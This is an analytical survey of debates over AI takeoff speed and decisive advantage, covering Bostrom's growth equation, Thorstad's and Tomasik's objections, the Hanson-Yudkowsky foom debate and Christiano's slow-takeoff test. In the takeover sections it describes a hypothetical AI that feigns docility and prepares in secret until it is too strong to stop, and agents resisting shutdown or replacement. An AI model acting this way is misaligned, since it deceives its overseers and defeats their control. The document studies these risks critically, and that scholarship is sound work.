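Citizens can change a world republic's goals, but the machine's top goal would come from its designers. Bostrom argued that the machine would protect that goal, because an agent can predict that giving up a goal makes it less likely to be achieved. His example was a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He also warned that the designers might build the machine to serve only themselves.

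At the time, Bostrom advised building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology and help people survive it. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan had put the two technologies in the same order for much the same reason.

### The growth equation

The 2003 paper covers the speed of takeoff in one paragraph, while *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) devotes a chapter to it. In the book, the takeoff begins when a machine matches a typical adult of 2014 who has the usual books and computers, and ends when the machine far exceeds all of humanity combined. The "crossover", after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, may come somewhere in between.

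The length of the takeoff determines what people can do about it. Over decades, they could train experts, try out different safeguards and negotiate treaties, and most of what they had prepared before the takeoff would be obsolete by the end. Over months or a few years, they could use existing institutions but not build new ones. Over hours or days, they could do little except carry out plans made earlier.

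Bostrom admitted that nothing in history resembles a fast or moderate takeoff. The nearest parallels are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. He still concluded that if a takeoff happens, "it will likely be explosive". His reasoning starts from an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

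Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so Bostrom called the equation qualitative, but made-up numbers can still show how much the rate of improvement depends on recalcitrance, the denominator.

Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, and its optimization power is *c* times its intelligence, *I*. Recalcitrance starts at *k*, the ratio *c/k* is 0.1 per month, and *I* starts at 1.

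- If recalcitrance stays at *k*, then d*I*/d*t* = 0.1*I*. Intelligence grows exponentially and doubles about every 7 months.
- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that it equals *k/I*, then d*I*/d*t* = 0.1*I*². The solution is *I* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), which shoots up to infinity at month 10.
- If recalcitrance rises with intelligence, so that it equals *kI*, then d*I*/d*t* = 0.1. Intelligence climbs in a straight line and has only doubled by month 10.

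| Month | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value | 2 |

Halfway through, the three systems are still fairly close together. No real system reaches infinity, so the middle column means only that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the equation stops it. Falling recalcitrance also does not guarantee a quick explosion. If recalcitrance falls only with the tenth root of intelligence, the blow-up comes at month 100, more than eight years after the start.

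In Bostrom's own illustration, people outside the system apply a constant effort to improving it, and its capacity doubles every 18 months, a rate he thought roughly matched the historical progress of hardware and software combined. Steady doubling from constant effort implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals everyone else's. From then on, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and the curve goes to infinity at 18 months.

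### How hard the next step would be

Bostrom needed reasons to think that recalcitrance would be low around the human level, and he looked for them in algorithms, content and hardware.

On algorithms, Bostrom suggested that programmers might be missing a single key insight. Once somebody found it, an AI could leap from below human level to far above it. Alternatively, a program might combine a set of special-purpose tricks with a general reasoner. Nobody would notice the reasoner improving while the tricks gave better answers, but once the reasoner overtook them, the whole system would suddenly start to improve.

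Brian Tomasik, a researcher concerned with reducing suffering, replied to these arguments in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). He found almost no precedent for an insight on that scale. The biggest advances in machine learning might halve an error rate, which can be very valuable commercially but is far less than a thousandfold gain. He thought nuclear weapons were perhaps the closest precedent, and probably an outlier. He also doubted that developers who constantly measure their system's performance would overlook the hidden reasoner.

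Bostrom also borrowed an argument from Yudkowsky about how people picture intelligence. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, a village idiot and Einstein are almost in the same place, though the gap between them looks huge to us. An AI moving slowly up that scale might therefore pass through the whole human range in a month or so. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, compared this with chess, where programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov. Chess programs did not design their own successors, so their history is little guide to growth after a crossover. But it suggests that the human range can be wide when people are doing the improving.

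Bostrom used "content" to mean everything a system knows, as distinct from how it thinks. He imagined an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a program of the time that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. Within weeks it would have mastered the Library of Congress. Tomasik asked why its owners would have waited, since they would already have given the internet to an earlier AI that read like a six-year-old. Companies have since done much as Tomasik expected, training language models on vast amounts of web text long before the models could reason as well as an adult, which left little of that material for a human-level system to absorb suddenly.

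Similarly, a million dollars could buy thousands of times more computing power for a program that runs on one personal computer, but not for one that already fills a supercomputer. Tomasik guessed that an all-out arms race might multiply funding by 10 or perhaps 50, and was not impressed by having fifty human-level AIs instead of one. He also expected the race to start earlier, since companies and armies would be unlikely to ignore an AI almost as clever as a person. Bostrom saw part of this problem himself. He wrote that the first human-level machine might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, so he would not rule out a slow takeoff.

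His other argument was that growth can speed up even if recalcitrance rises somewhat, provided optimization power rises faster. A promising project attracts money and researchers, and after the crossover the system does more and more of the work itself. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a mostly admiring review of the book, reported that Grace had found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and its later progress. Brundage also quoted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who suspected that both AI and human intelligence might run into a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity.

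Tomasik doubted that anything special happens at the crossover. He argued that programmers today are improving something much less clever than themselves, which ought to be easier than improving an equal. Growth in the world economy also drives further growth, without an explosion. He thought the best arguments for Bostrom's view were about speed and copying. A human-level AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers. But he expected far more than 10,000 AI developers to be working by then, helped by many systems just below human level. He wrote that imagining the first human-level AI in today's world is like imagining a *Tyrannosaurus rex* in a modern city. He still thought Bostrom might be right.

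### Thorstad's five objections

A decade later, the philosopher David Thorstad made a more systematic attack in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He granted that machines might approach human intelligence, but disputed that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

His first objection is that very rapid growth often flattens out, so anyone who predicts that it will last needs unusually good evidence. A model published in 1960 projected that the world's population would reach infinity in 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

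Good ideas also get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Thorstad's third point is that one bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's steps become instantaneous and the rest don't change, the program runs only ten times faster. Fourth, hardware has physical limits. Chips overheat, the factories that make them cost billions, and the best transistors are only about ten atoms across.

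His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

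The points about bottlenecks and physical limits mostly concern where growth stops. Bostrom agreed that it would stop somewhere. A tenfold gain would still matter a great deal if one company made it in a month and its rivals could not copy it. Thorstad's conclusion is about growth across several orders of magnitude, which the limits are much more likely to constrain.

Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's 18-month model. Computer hardware did double regularly, but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He infers that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising, the opposite of what the model assumes.

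Thorstad is right about the effort, but his inference does not follow on Bostrom's definition, which measures effort per *unit* of improvement rather than per doubling. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years, and so did the number added each year. Eighteen times the effort therefore produced about three million times the yearly gain. If AIs did the research and their number grew in step with the hardware, they would supply about three million times as much effort, when eighteen times was enough to keep up the old pace. Progress would then accelerate until a bottleneck or a physical limit stopped it. Thorstad acknowledges that some models used to argue for explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

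Much therefore depends on Thorstad's last objection, that each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence. If that is right, recalcitrance really has been rising. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level of play, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The argument depends on how much AI research a system can do, which neither ratings nor transistor counts measure. Thorstad asks believers in an explosion to say what they mean by intelligence and show that it grows as they claim. Bostrom's book does not do this, so he gave good reasons to think an explosive takeoff possible but not enough to call it likely.

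### From the length of the takeoff to the number of winners

The number of winners depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how far the leading project is ahead of the next. For evidence on that gap, Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century military and space technologies.

| Technology | First country | Approximate lead over the second (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
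| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

With leads like these, in all six cases the leading project would complete a two-day takeoff before the second project began its own. If takeoff lasted ten years, the second project would always begin before the leader finished. If it lasted one year, this would happen in three of the six cases. Bostrom likewise concluded that two projects were very unlikely to share a fast takeoff and very likely to share a slow one, while a moderate takeoff could easily go either way.

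Six races between governments are a small sample, and none involved software. Bostrom mentioned two discoveries in cryptography that may be more comparable to AI. British government cryptographers had worked out the ideas behind two methods of public-key encryption by the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. The gap lasted years only because the British kept their work secret.

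Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time without finishing together. Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, in which the leader starts six months before the second project. Their takeoffs overlap, but the leader finishes in month 12 and the second project doesn't reach its crossover until month 15. He compared them to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once the first reaches the top and starts to coast down.

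How much the gap widens depends on the shape of growth. If each of the three systems in the earlier example has a rival exactly one month behind, the leader with constant recalcitrance is always about 10.5% ahead. With rising recalcitrance, the leader's percentage lead shrinks. With falling recalcitrance, the leader is at 100 in month 9.9, while its rival is at about 9. Exponential growth can also produce an overwhelming lead if it is fast enough. A system that doubled every day would be about a billion times ahead of a rival one month behind. To judge a lead measured in months, we therefore need to know how many times the leader doubles in that period.

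The leader must also stop others from copying its work. Bostrom thought imitation would usually help the projects that were behind, but that a project far enough behind might no longer understand the work it was trying to copy. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees for rivals to bribe or hire away.

When Katja Grace's reading group on the book discussed this chapter in October 2014, Grace pointed out that before the crossover, by definition, most of the improvement comes from outside the system, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In Bostrom's one-year example, the period before the crossover is the first nine months. Her point is strongest if the improvement comes from published research and better chips, which rivals can use too, and weaker if the project's own staff do most of the work, since they can keep it to themselves.

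Others in the group discussed how far ahead a small team would need to get. One starting point was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, later a leading AI alignment researcher, noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that after a thousandfold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A reader objected that an AI could steal what it needed, or concentrate on a small but vital target such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize a hugely productive firm's assets than to let the firm seize theirs.

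He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they took most people by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also described a less obvious route to such an advantage, in which the world's resources keep the same owners but change in value. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if its kind of research suddenly became far more important than anything else. If that happened slowly, others would have time to buy in.

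Bostrom expected a state that saw an intelligence explosion coming to nationalise any promising project on its territory, and perhaps to steal or destroy projects abroad. But he thought it might not see one coming, particularly if the subject had become associated with cranks. He suggested that activists might want to plan mainly for worlds in which governments stay oblivious, because a few people can make the most difference there, even if they think governments are more likely to end up in charge. This may be sensible advice for an individual, but when a whole movement follows it, the scenarios in its writings are no longer a good guide to what its members think will happen.

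### Why an AI would press its lead

A project with a decisive advantage might still choose not to use it. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not conquer the world. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, among others, wanted it to make or threaten a first strike on the Soviet Union. In 1946, the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its monopoly and an international agency would control nuclear technology. Stalin refused because the other powers could easily have outvoted him.

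Bostrom listed the things that hold people back in such a position, and argued that each might be weaker or absent in an AI.

People get less out of each extra unit of wealth or territory. Few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and no normal government would risk its whole territory for a 10% chance of one ten times larger. An AI that valued the last unit as much as the first would be indifferent to either bet, and would take either one at slightly better odds. People also follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefits, and they hesitate because revolutions often disappoint those who start them. An AI might have no such rules, and a superintelligence might foresee the results more clearly.

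Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and shut out the rest, then 35 of the 60 can shut out the other 25, and 20 of those 35 can shut out the other 15. All 100 therefore have a reason to uphold the existing rules. A single AI with one set of goals does not have this problem.

Finally, world conquest in the 1940s would have killed an enormous number of people. A country that could disarm every other at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be much more tempted to try it.

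Most of this shows only that an AI *could* lack human restraints. Designers might give it firm prohibitions, or goals that modest resources would satisfy. Bostrom claimed that nobody should count on such restraints appearing by themselves. The point about the difficulty of conquest doesn't depend on how AI minds work, because a large enough lead makes conquest easy for whoever holds it, including a human government.

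Bostrom did not assume that a takeover must be bad. He imagined a leading power that persuades the world's people to disarm and join a fair, representative world government, and he doubted that there would be a convincing moral objection to making this arrangement permanent. One possible objection is that the power in his example persuades people with superhuman propaganda. They would have so little chance of refusing that it is hard to say how much their agreement matters.

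### From a lead to a catastrophe

Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* describes how a superintelligence might take over. Bostrom lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. A system good enough at improving its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the others. In his scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be docile, and acts openly once it is too strong to stop. He uses Yudkowsky's story of proteins ordered by email as an example of how this might happen.

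The scenario assumes that the AI "has as yet no peers", and so assumes the answer to the previous chapter's question. Bostrom was clear that this assumption matters. Without opposition, a patient and careful system could start from fairly modest abilities, develop whatever else it needed, and eventually spread through much of the reachable universe with self-replicating probes. If it faced opposition, the outcome would depend on how its abilities compared with everyone else's, so a superintelligence among equals might have all six superpowers and still be unable to take over.

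Two further claims concern what the winner would do with its position. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In Brundage's example, a being as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, want only to count the blades of grass in a garden. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, such as resources and survival, since even the grass-counter could not finish if someone switched it off.

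Chapter 8 combines these claims with the earlier ones. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's map of the central argument, gives the argument a cautious conclusion, that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and human extinction is a plausible default outcome of it. In one kind of failure, the AI carries out its instructions in a way nobody wanted. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. In another kind of failure, the AI has a harmless goal but turns everything in reach into equipment for pursuing it, as in the paperclip example.

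Thorstad points out that much of this depends on the growth claims. If superintelligence emerges slowly, more projects have time to compete for power and people have time to react. If growth stops sooner, the AI may never have the abilities that the takeover requires. He acknowledges that later authors have argued for catastrophe without an intelligence explosion, but thinks they have more to prove.

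### Worlds with several winners

Chapter 11 is about multipolar outcomes, in which no one gains a decisive advantage. It runs to 26 of the book's 260 pages. Chapter 14 also discusses races and collaboration between AI projects, but the chapters on how to control an AI and what goals to give it take up far more space.

Bostrom did not consider a multipolar world a safe alternative. The chapter covers wages and unemployment, the ownership of capital, population growth, and the treatment of digital workers, with headings such as "Voluntary slavery, casual death". Part of the problem follows from the economics of copying, which he had described in chapter 4, and would arise even if no AI rebelled or won. If anyone can copy a digital worker, investors will keep buying computers to run more copies until the last one earns only what it costs to run. If that cost is two dollars an hour, anyone doing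 the same work has to accept about the same wage, and people who cannot live on that must depend on savings, property or the state.

Under another heading, "Evolution is not necessarily up", Bostrom returns to a worry from his 2005 paper. Competition rewards whatever copies itself and earns most efficiently, which may not include the things people value. The paper's remedy was a singleton that could change the rules of the competition.

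The last third of the chapter covers how a singleton might still form after the transition, through a second leap in technology, large groups of AIs that act as one, or a treaty. Tomasik, who expected a gradual takeoff, also thought a singleton plausible in the long run. He argued that a computer, unlike a human king worried about rebellion, can reprogram its servants to want to obey. He added that competition can end at any time, whereas a singleton, once formed, may last indefinitely.

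That argument is powerful if its premises hold. If a permanent singleton has a 1% chance of forming each year, the chance that one forms within a century is about 63%, and within a thousand years it is nearly certain. But the yearly chance might shrink as rivals learn to guard against each other, or as they spread into space. And, as Tomasik allowed, a singleton that began as an agreement between factions might break up if the factions still wanted different things.

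## Hanson's case for gradual and widely shared growth

Bostrom and Tomasik thought a singleton might still form after a long period in which many AIs compete. Robin Hanson thought such competition was far more likely, because he could not see how one project would outgrow the rest of the world combined. He debated this with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2008, with guest posts from Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same circle, and the economist James Miller. The two debated in person in 2011, and MIRI published the whole exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI suddenly becoming far more capable.

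Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, expected its impact and risk to be almost unprecedented, and wanted some people to work on making it friendly. A writer at Econlib (2013), who shared Hanson's view that growth would be gradual and decentralised, was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence seriously at all. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

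Yudkowsky remarked that most people who rejected his scenario objected to the word "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Hanson also expected very fast growth, but thought the whole economy would speed up together.

Whether one project can overtake the rest of the world depends heavily on how much faster it grows. A project that starts with 0.1% of the world's AI capacity needs about ten more doublings than everyone else to match their combined capacity. If it doubles every day while the rest of the world doubles every four weeks, it catches up in less than eleven days. If it doubles every three weeks instead, it needs 120 weeks, and by then the rest of the world's capacity has grown about a billionfold.

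### Engelbart and the tools that make tools

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary business plan. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

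Hanson then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to help people think better, including about how to improve computers. In 1968 his team gave a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco their first look at the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart had understood how powerful computers would become long before most people did, and he had a skilled team building tools that could help them build better tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The mouse came into wide use, but the team never got far ahead of others, even at making tools.

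Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He did not think Engelbart had missed some key idea, and he doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky was astonished by the comparison of a computer mouse with a self-improving AI. He replied that Engelbart's tools made it easier to type up ideas, but the harder work of having them happened in brains that no tool could change. A writer who seems 20% more productive may be only 2% better at the part that leads to better tools. Engelbart also got nearly all his progress from outside. If a team creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would be in a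 different position if it could do the thinking itself, and so replace more and more of the outside world's engineers.

Both men therefore thought Engelbart failed for much the same reason, his dependence on everyone else. The case is fairly weak evidence about AI, since he ran one small team, never tried to keep his inventions to himself and was not trying to take over anything. But it shows that an early start and a loop of tools improving tools are not enough.

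EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, came closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. It could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules for inventing new rules. It became champion at a space-war game without having played a human before, and then it ran out of useful changes to make. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the kind of insight that lets people skip most of the possibilities. Lenat concluded that it knew too little, and went on to build Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible. If knowledge is the bottleneck, a clever redesign will not put one program ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless because it stored sentences without understanding them.

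### Earlier accelerations

Hanson's broader evidence came from the history of growth. He counted about four times when growth suddenly became much faster: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, of humans about 2 million years ago, of farming about 10,000 years ago and of industry about 200 years ago. He thought another was due within a century or so, but put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

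Humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but no single tribe or firm did the same with farming or industry. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to contain, since people could watch a neighbour's farm or hire away a factory's mechanic. He listed factors that widen or narrow a winner's lead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks if competitors can copy each other, or if they buy parts from each other, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement.

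Growth in Hanson's account is widely shared only in a relative sense. Britain industrialised first and acquired a vast empire before Germany and the United States caught up. Hanson acknowledged that the few places that adopted a new way of life early gained so much that they eventually converted or displaced others. His history is good evidence against a takeover by one small team, but it is much less reassuring for people in countries that start late.

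### Chimpanzees and copying

Yudkowsky answered with the rise of humans, the case that Hanson's own list treated as the most unequal. He wrote a dialogue set before civilisation in which a sceptic refuses to believe that early humans will get far ahead of chimpanzees. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of human genes, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas and should keep up. Chimpanzees did not keep up, and Yudkowsky thought a small difference between AIs might matter as much as that genetic difference did.

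Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind because they could not copy what humans had. Genes do not cross between species, so the new kind of brain could spread only as humans spread. But humans can imitate and talk, so their inventions have spread from one group to another ever since. He asked why AIs would be more like separate species than like separate firms, and why an unfriendly AI with a new discovery would fight rather than trade.

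Yudkowsky's main answer, in a post on locality, argued that AI projects of the time had so little in common that they could hardly exchange anything. A programmer could buy a database of chess games but not another program's understanding of chess. Even if two copies of one program were shown the same apple, each would store what it learned in a form the other could not read. An AI would find it far easier to rewrite its own code than to sell the change to an AI built differently. He allowed that a few general insights would be worth trading, but thought AIs able to use them would already be clever enough to start a takeoff by themselves.

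This is a barrier to selling parts, but companies can copy each other in other ways. A rival's engineers may only need to hear that an approach works, and a thief can take a whole program without understanding it, which nobody could do with a human brain. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on how varied AI designs were in 2008. He described this variety as a fact about the field at the time and left it to Hanson to show that it would change.

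He had a second answer that did not depend on the first. Even if AIs trade freely and grow together, biological humans cannot install the improvements, so they become like a country in which nobody can invest. The AIs might compromise among themselves, take off at the same time and use up the living world. In that case, humanity could lose everything even if Hanson is right about locality.

### Growth that feeds on itself

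Yudkowsky also made a mathematical case for a sudden takeoff. A $100 bond that pays $10 a year earns $100 over ten years if the owner spends the interest, but about $159 if she buys more bonds with it, because her income then grows with her holdings. He argued that progress made by unchanging human brains had been like spending the interest, and that progress made by a self-improving AI would be like reinvesting it. He thought the AI's progress would almost always either stall or explode, because steady growth at a pace comfortable for humans would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

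Hanson compared the fast-takeoff scenario with the business plans of the dot-com boom, in which sales grew slowly and then shot up. An entrepreneur can show that half of all possible demand models lead to billions in profit, but very few million-dollar investments earn that much. Hanson also denied that the feedback behind the scenario was new. Cheaper transport creates larger markets, larger markets support specialised transport firms, and those firms make transport cheaper still. Economies are full of such loops, and most weaken as people use up the easy gains. Yudkowsky replied that none of these loops involves a mind redesigning minds.

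Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to rely on theories that economists had tested for decades, and complained that Yudkowsky was asking people to trust ideas he had made up himself. Yudkowsky asked whether computer chips would have improved at the same rate since 1970 if the researchers developing them had been running on those chips. Hanson pointed to a growth model he had written in 1998. Yudkowsky read it and found that it made machine workers cheaper over time but left out the possibility that they might think faster than people. Hanson defended the simplification as standard, then accepted that it would be reasonable to treat the speed of researchers separately.

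That criticism was fair, since speed is one of the strongest reasons to expect something new. But Yudkowsky never produced a model of his own in the debate. He said that real life would contain too many jumps and bottlenecks to model, and he made only qualitative predictions. Hanson had asked specifically for a reason to think an AI would improve faster than rival teams could catch up or react. Yudkowsky's nearest answer was a scenario about uploaded human brains, or emulations. If they run 10,000 times faster than people, a 50-minute lead gives them almost a year of extra work. The example shows how a small lead could matter once emulations run that fast, but Yudkowsky conceded that the advantage disappears if the first ones run slowly.

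### Hanson's reply to *Superintelligence*

Hanson read Bostrom's book when it appeared in 2014 and thought his objection still held. In "I Still Don't Get Foom", a post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks. Brains and computers do those tasks by combining modules, and a system that performs well across a wide range probably needs thousands of good modules. A project that wants to out-innovate the world must therefore make thousands of things better while everyone else is trying to do the same. Keeping its work secret stops others from building on it, but the project also loses the income it could have earned from sales.

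Hanson asked readers to imagine someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. They might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it about in the town square, demanding obedience. Industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson had spent nine years as an AI researcher, and said he had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. He also thought most software advances had come only once hardware was cheap enough, and rivals can buy that hardware too.

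Hanson's complaint that Bostrom simply assumed a local explosion is too harsh, because the book gives several reasons why a system might improve very quickly. But most of these reasons would apply to the second project as well as the first, and Hanson was right that Bostrom said much less about why the rest of the world would not advance too. The weak point in Hanson's own argument is the claim about modules. If one general method of learning could produce most of them, a project would not have to improve each by hand. Hanson considered this and doubted that any such method would be found.

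Hanson made one exception, for brain emulation. An emulation is nearly useless until it works, and then it can do a person's job, so whoever completes the last step might gain a great deal at once. The exception is important because in 2008 he had thought emulation would probably arrive before hand-written AI.

Hanson took the same position in later statements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says the question is how "lumpy" progress is. He argues that innovation consists mostly of many little things, that citations show no lumpiness in any academic field, and that human-level AI is probably at least a century away and unlikely to come without much warning. In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson and Hanania (2023) discussed Hanson's view that firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly.

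### Danger without a takeover

The most immediate danger in Hanson's future is conflict. He argued that people can turn any important technology into a total war if they believe the other side already has. Miller had just described how this might happen, with the American and Chinese militaries both preferring to go slowly and make AI friendly, but each rushing because the other might. Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win, and that governments had wasted a lot of money on imagined races. In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that many people would see the Singularity Institute's plan to build an AI and take over the world as an act of war against them, however generous the AI's goals.

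Yudkowsky objected that he had never stabbed anyone in the throat. He also thought some technologies let one side win regardless of what people believe about them, and that keeping quiet about those would not help. Hanson agreed that he might well join the project if he accepted all of Yudkowsky's assumptions.

Competition could also be harsh without any war. Hanson, like Bostrom, expected copying to push digital workers' wages down towards the cost of running them. Shulman imagined a data centre with millions of copies of Alice, an expert in a programming language that has just gone out of fashion. The owner plans to replace them all with copies of Bob. Shulman doubted that the Alices would accept this without resisting. He added that if the owners had enough control to make them accept it, somebody could use the same control to build a singleton. Hanson replied that repossessing a computer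 and checking a worker's record for violence fell far short of world dictatorship, and that a possible person would prefer a short life to none.

Over a longer period, competition would change what the winners want, even if nobody chose that outcome. Parents pass on only half their genes to each child, so Hanson reasoned that creatures like us evolved to value the next generation's resources at about half our own. A mind that reproduces by copying itself has no such reason for impatience, and its patience might help it do better in the long run. Yudkowsky found a future without any central control abhorrent, partly because of Hanson's papers on colonists who burn up the resources of space in a race to claim them. Hanson granted that a singleton might be desirable if people could choose the right sort, but feared that creating one might take a war.

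In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually, and that its rulers are unlikely to be very similar to us. Hanson is calmer about this than most people. In a later post, quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he compares the fear of AI with older fears about immigrants, or about young people who question tradition. The comparison is a useful reply to the idea that any change in values is a disaster, but it is weaker as reassurance, because immigrants and young people are human and share far more with the people who worry about them than an AI might.

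### What would count against each side

Yudkowsky said his analysis ruled out some outcomes. He did not expect a crude self-improving AI to climb from stupidity to the level of a very clever human and then stop. He also did not expect programmers to be able to push an AI smoothly through the human range and somewhat beyond it without setting off an intelligence explosion. He thought a smooth climb as far as average human ability was possible but unlikely, and said it would count against him to some degree. He also ruled out what he took to be Hanson's scenario, an economy of specialised AIs that trade skills and match humans only as a group. He argued that a system would need a mind that could learn many other jobs to do original biology research as a person does.

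Hanson expected jumps in growth to be worldwide, but said he would change his mind about locality if the barriers to sharing AI advances turned out to be more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than the ones between farmers or factories. Two of his other predictions are easier to check. He wrote in 1999 that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone built a single program that could pass for human in conversation. He also expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed.

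## Later researchers' case for AI catastrophe without a sudden jump

From about 2018, some researchers accepted much of Hanson's picture of gradual and widely shared growth but still feared misaligned AI. The best known is Paul Christiano, who had debated Bostrom's book in Grace's reading group. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, describes him as having taken over the gradualist side from Hanson. He is a gradualist only by comparison, since he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

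### A "slow" takeoff that lasts a few years

In 2018 Christiano proposed a way to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one without measuring intelligence. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year, which is faster than China has grown in any year since its reforms began in 1978. These two invented paths show how the test works:

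| Year | Growth in a slow takeoff | Growth in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 35% | 30% |
| 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | |

On the slow path, output more than doubles between the start of year 2 and the end of year 5, and doubles within a single year for the first time in year 7. On the fast path, output grows by only 55% in the four years before the year it doubles. But even on the slow path, the world economy grows sevenfold in seven years. AI Impacts compares Christiano's measure with Bostrom's takeoff classes, under which a seven-year takeoff would count as moderate.

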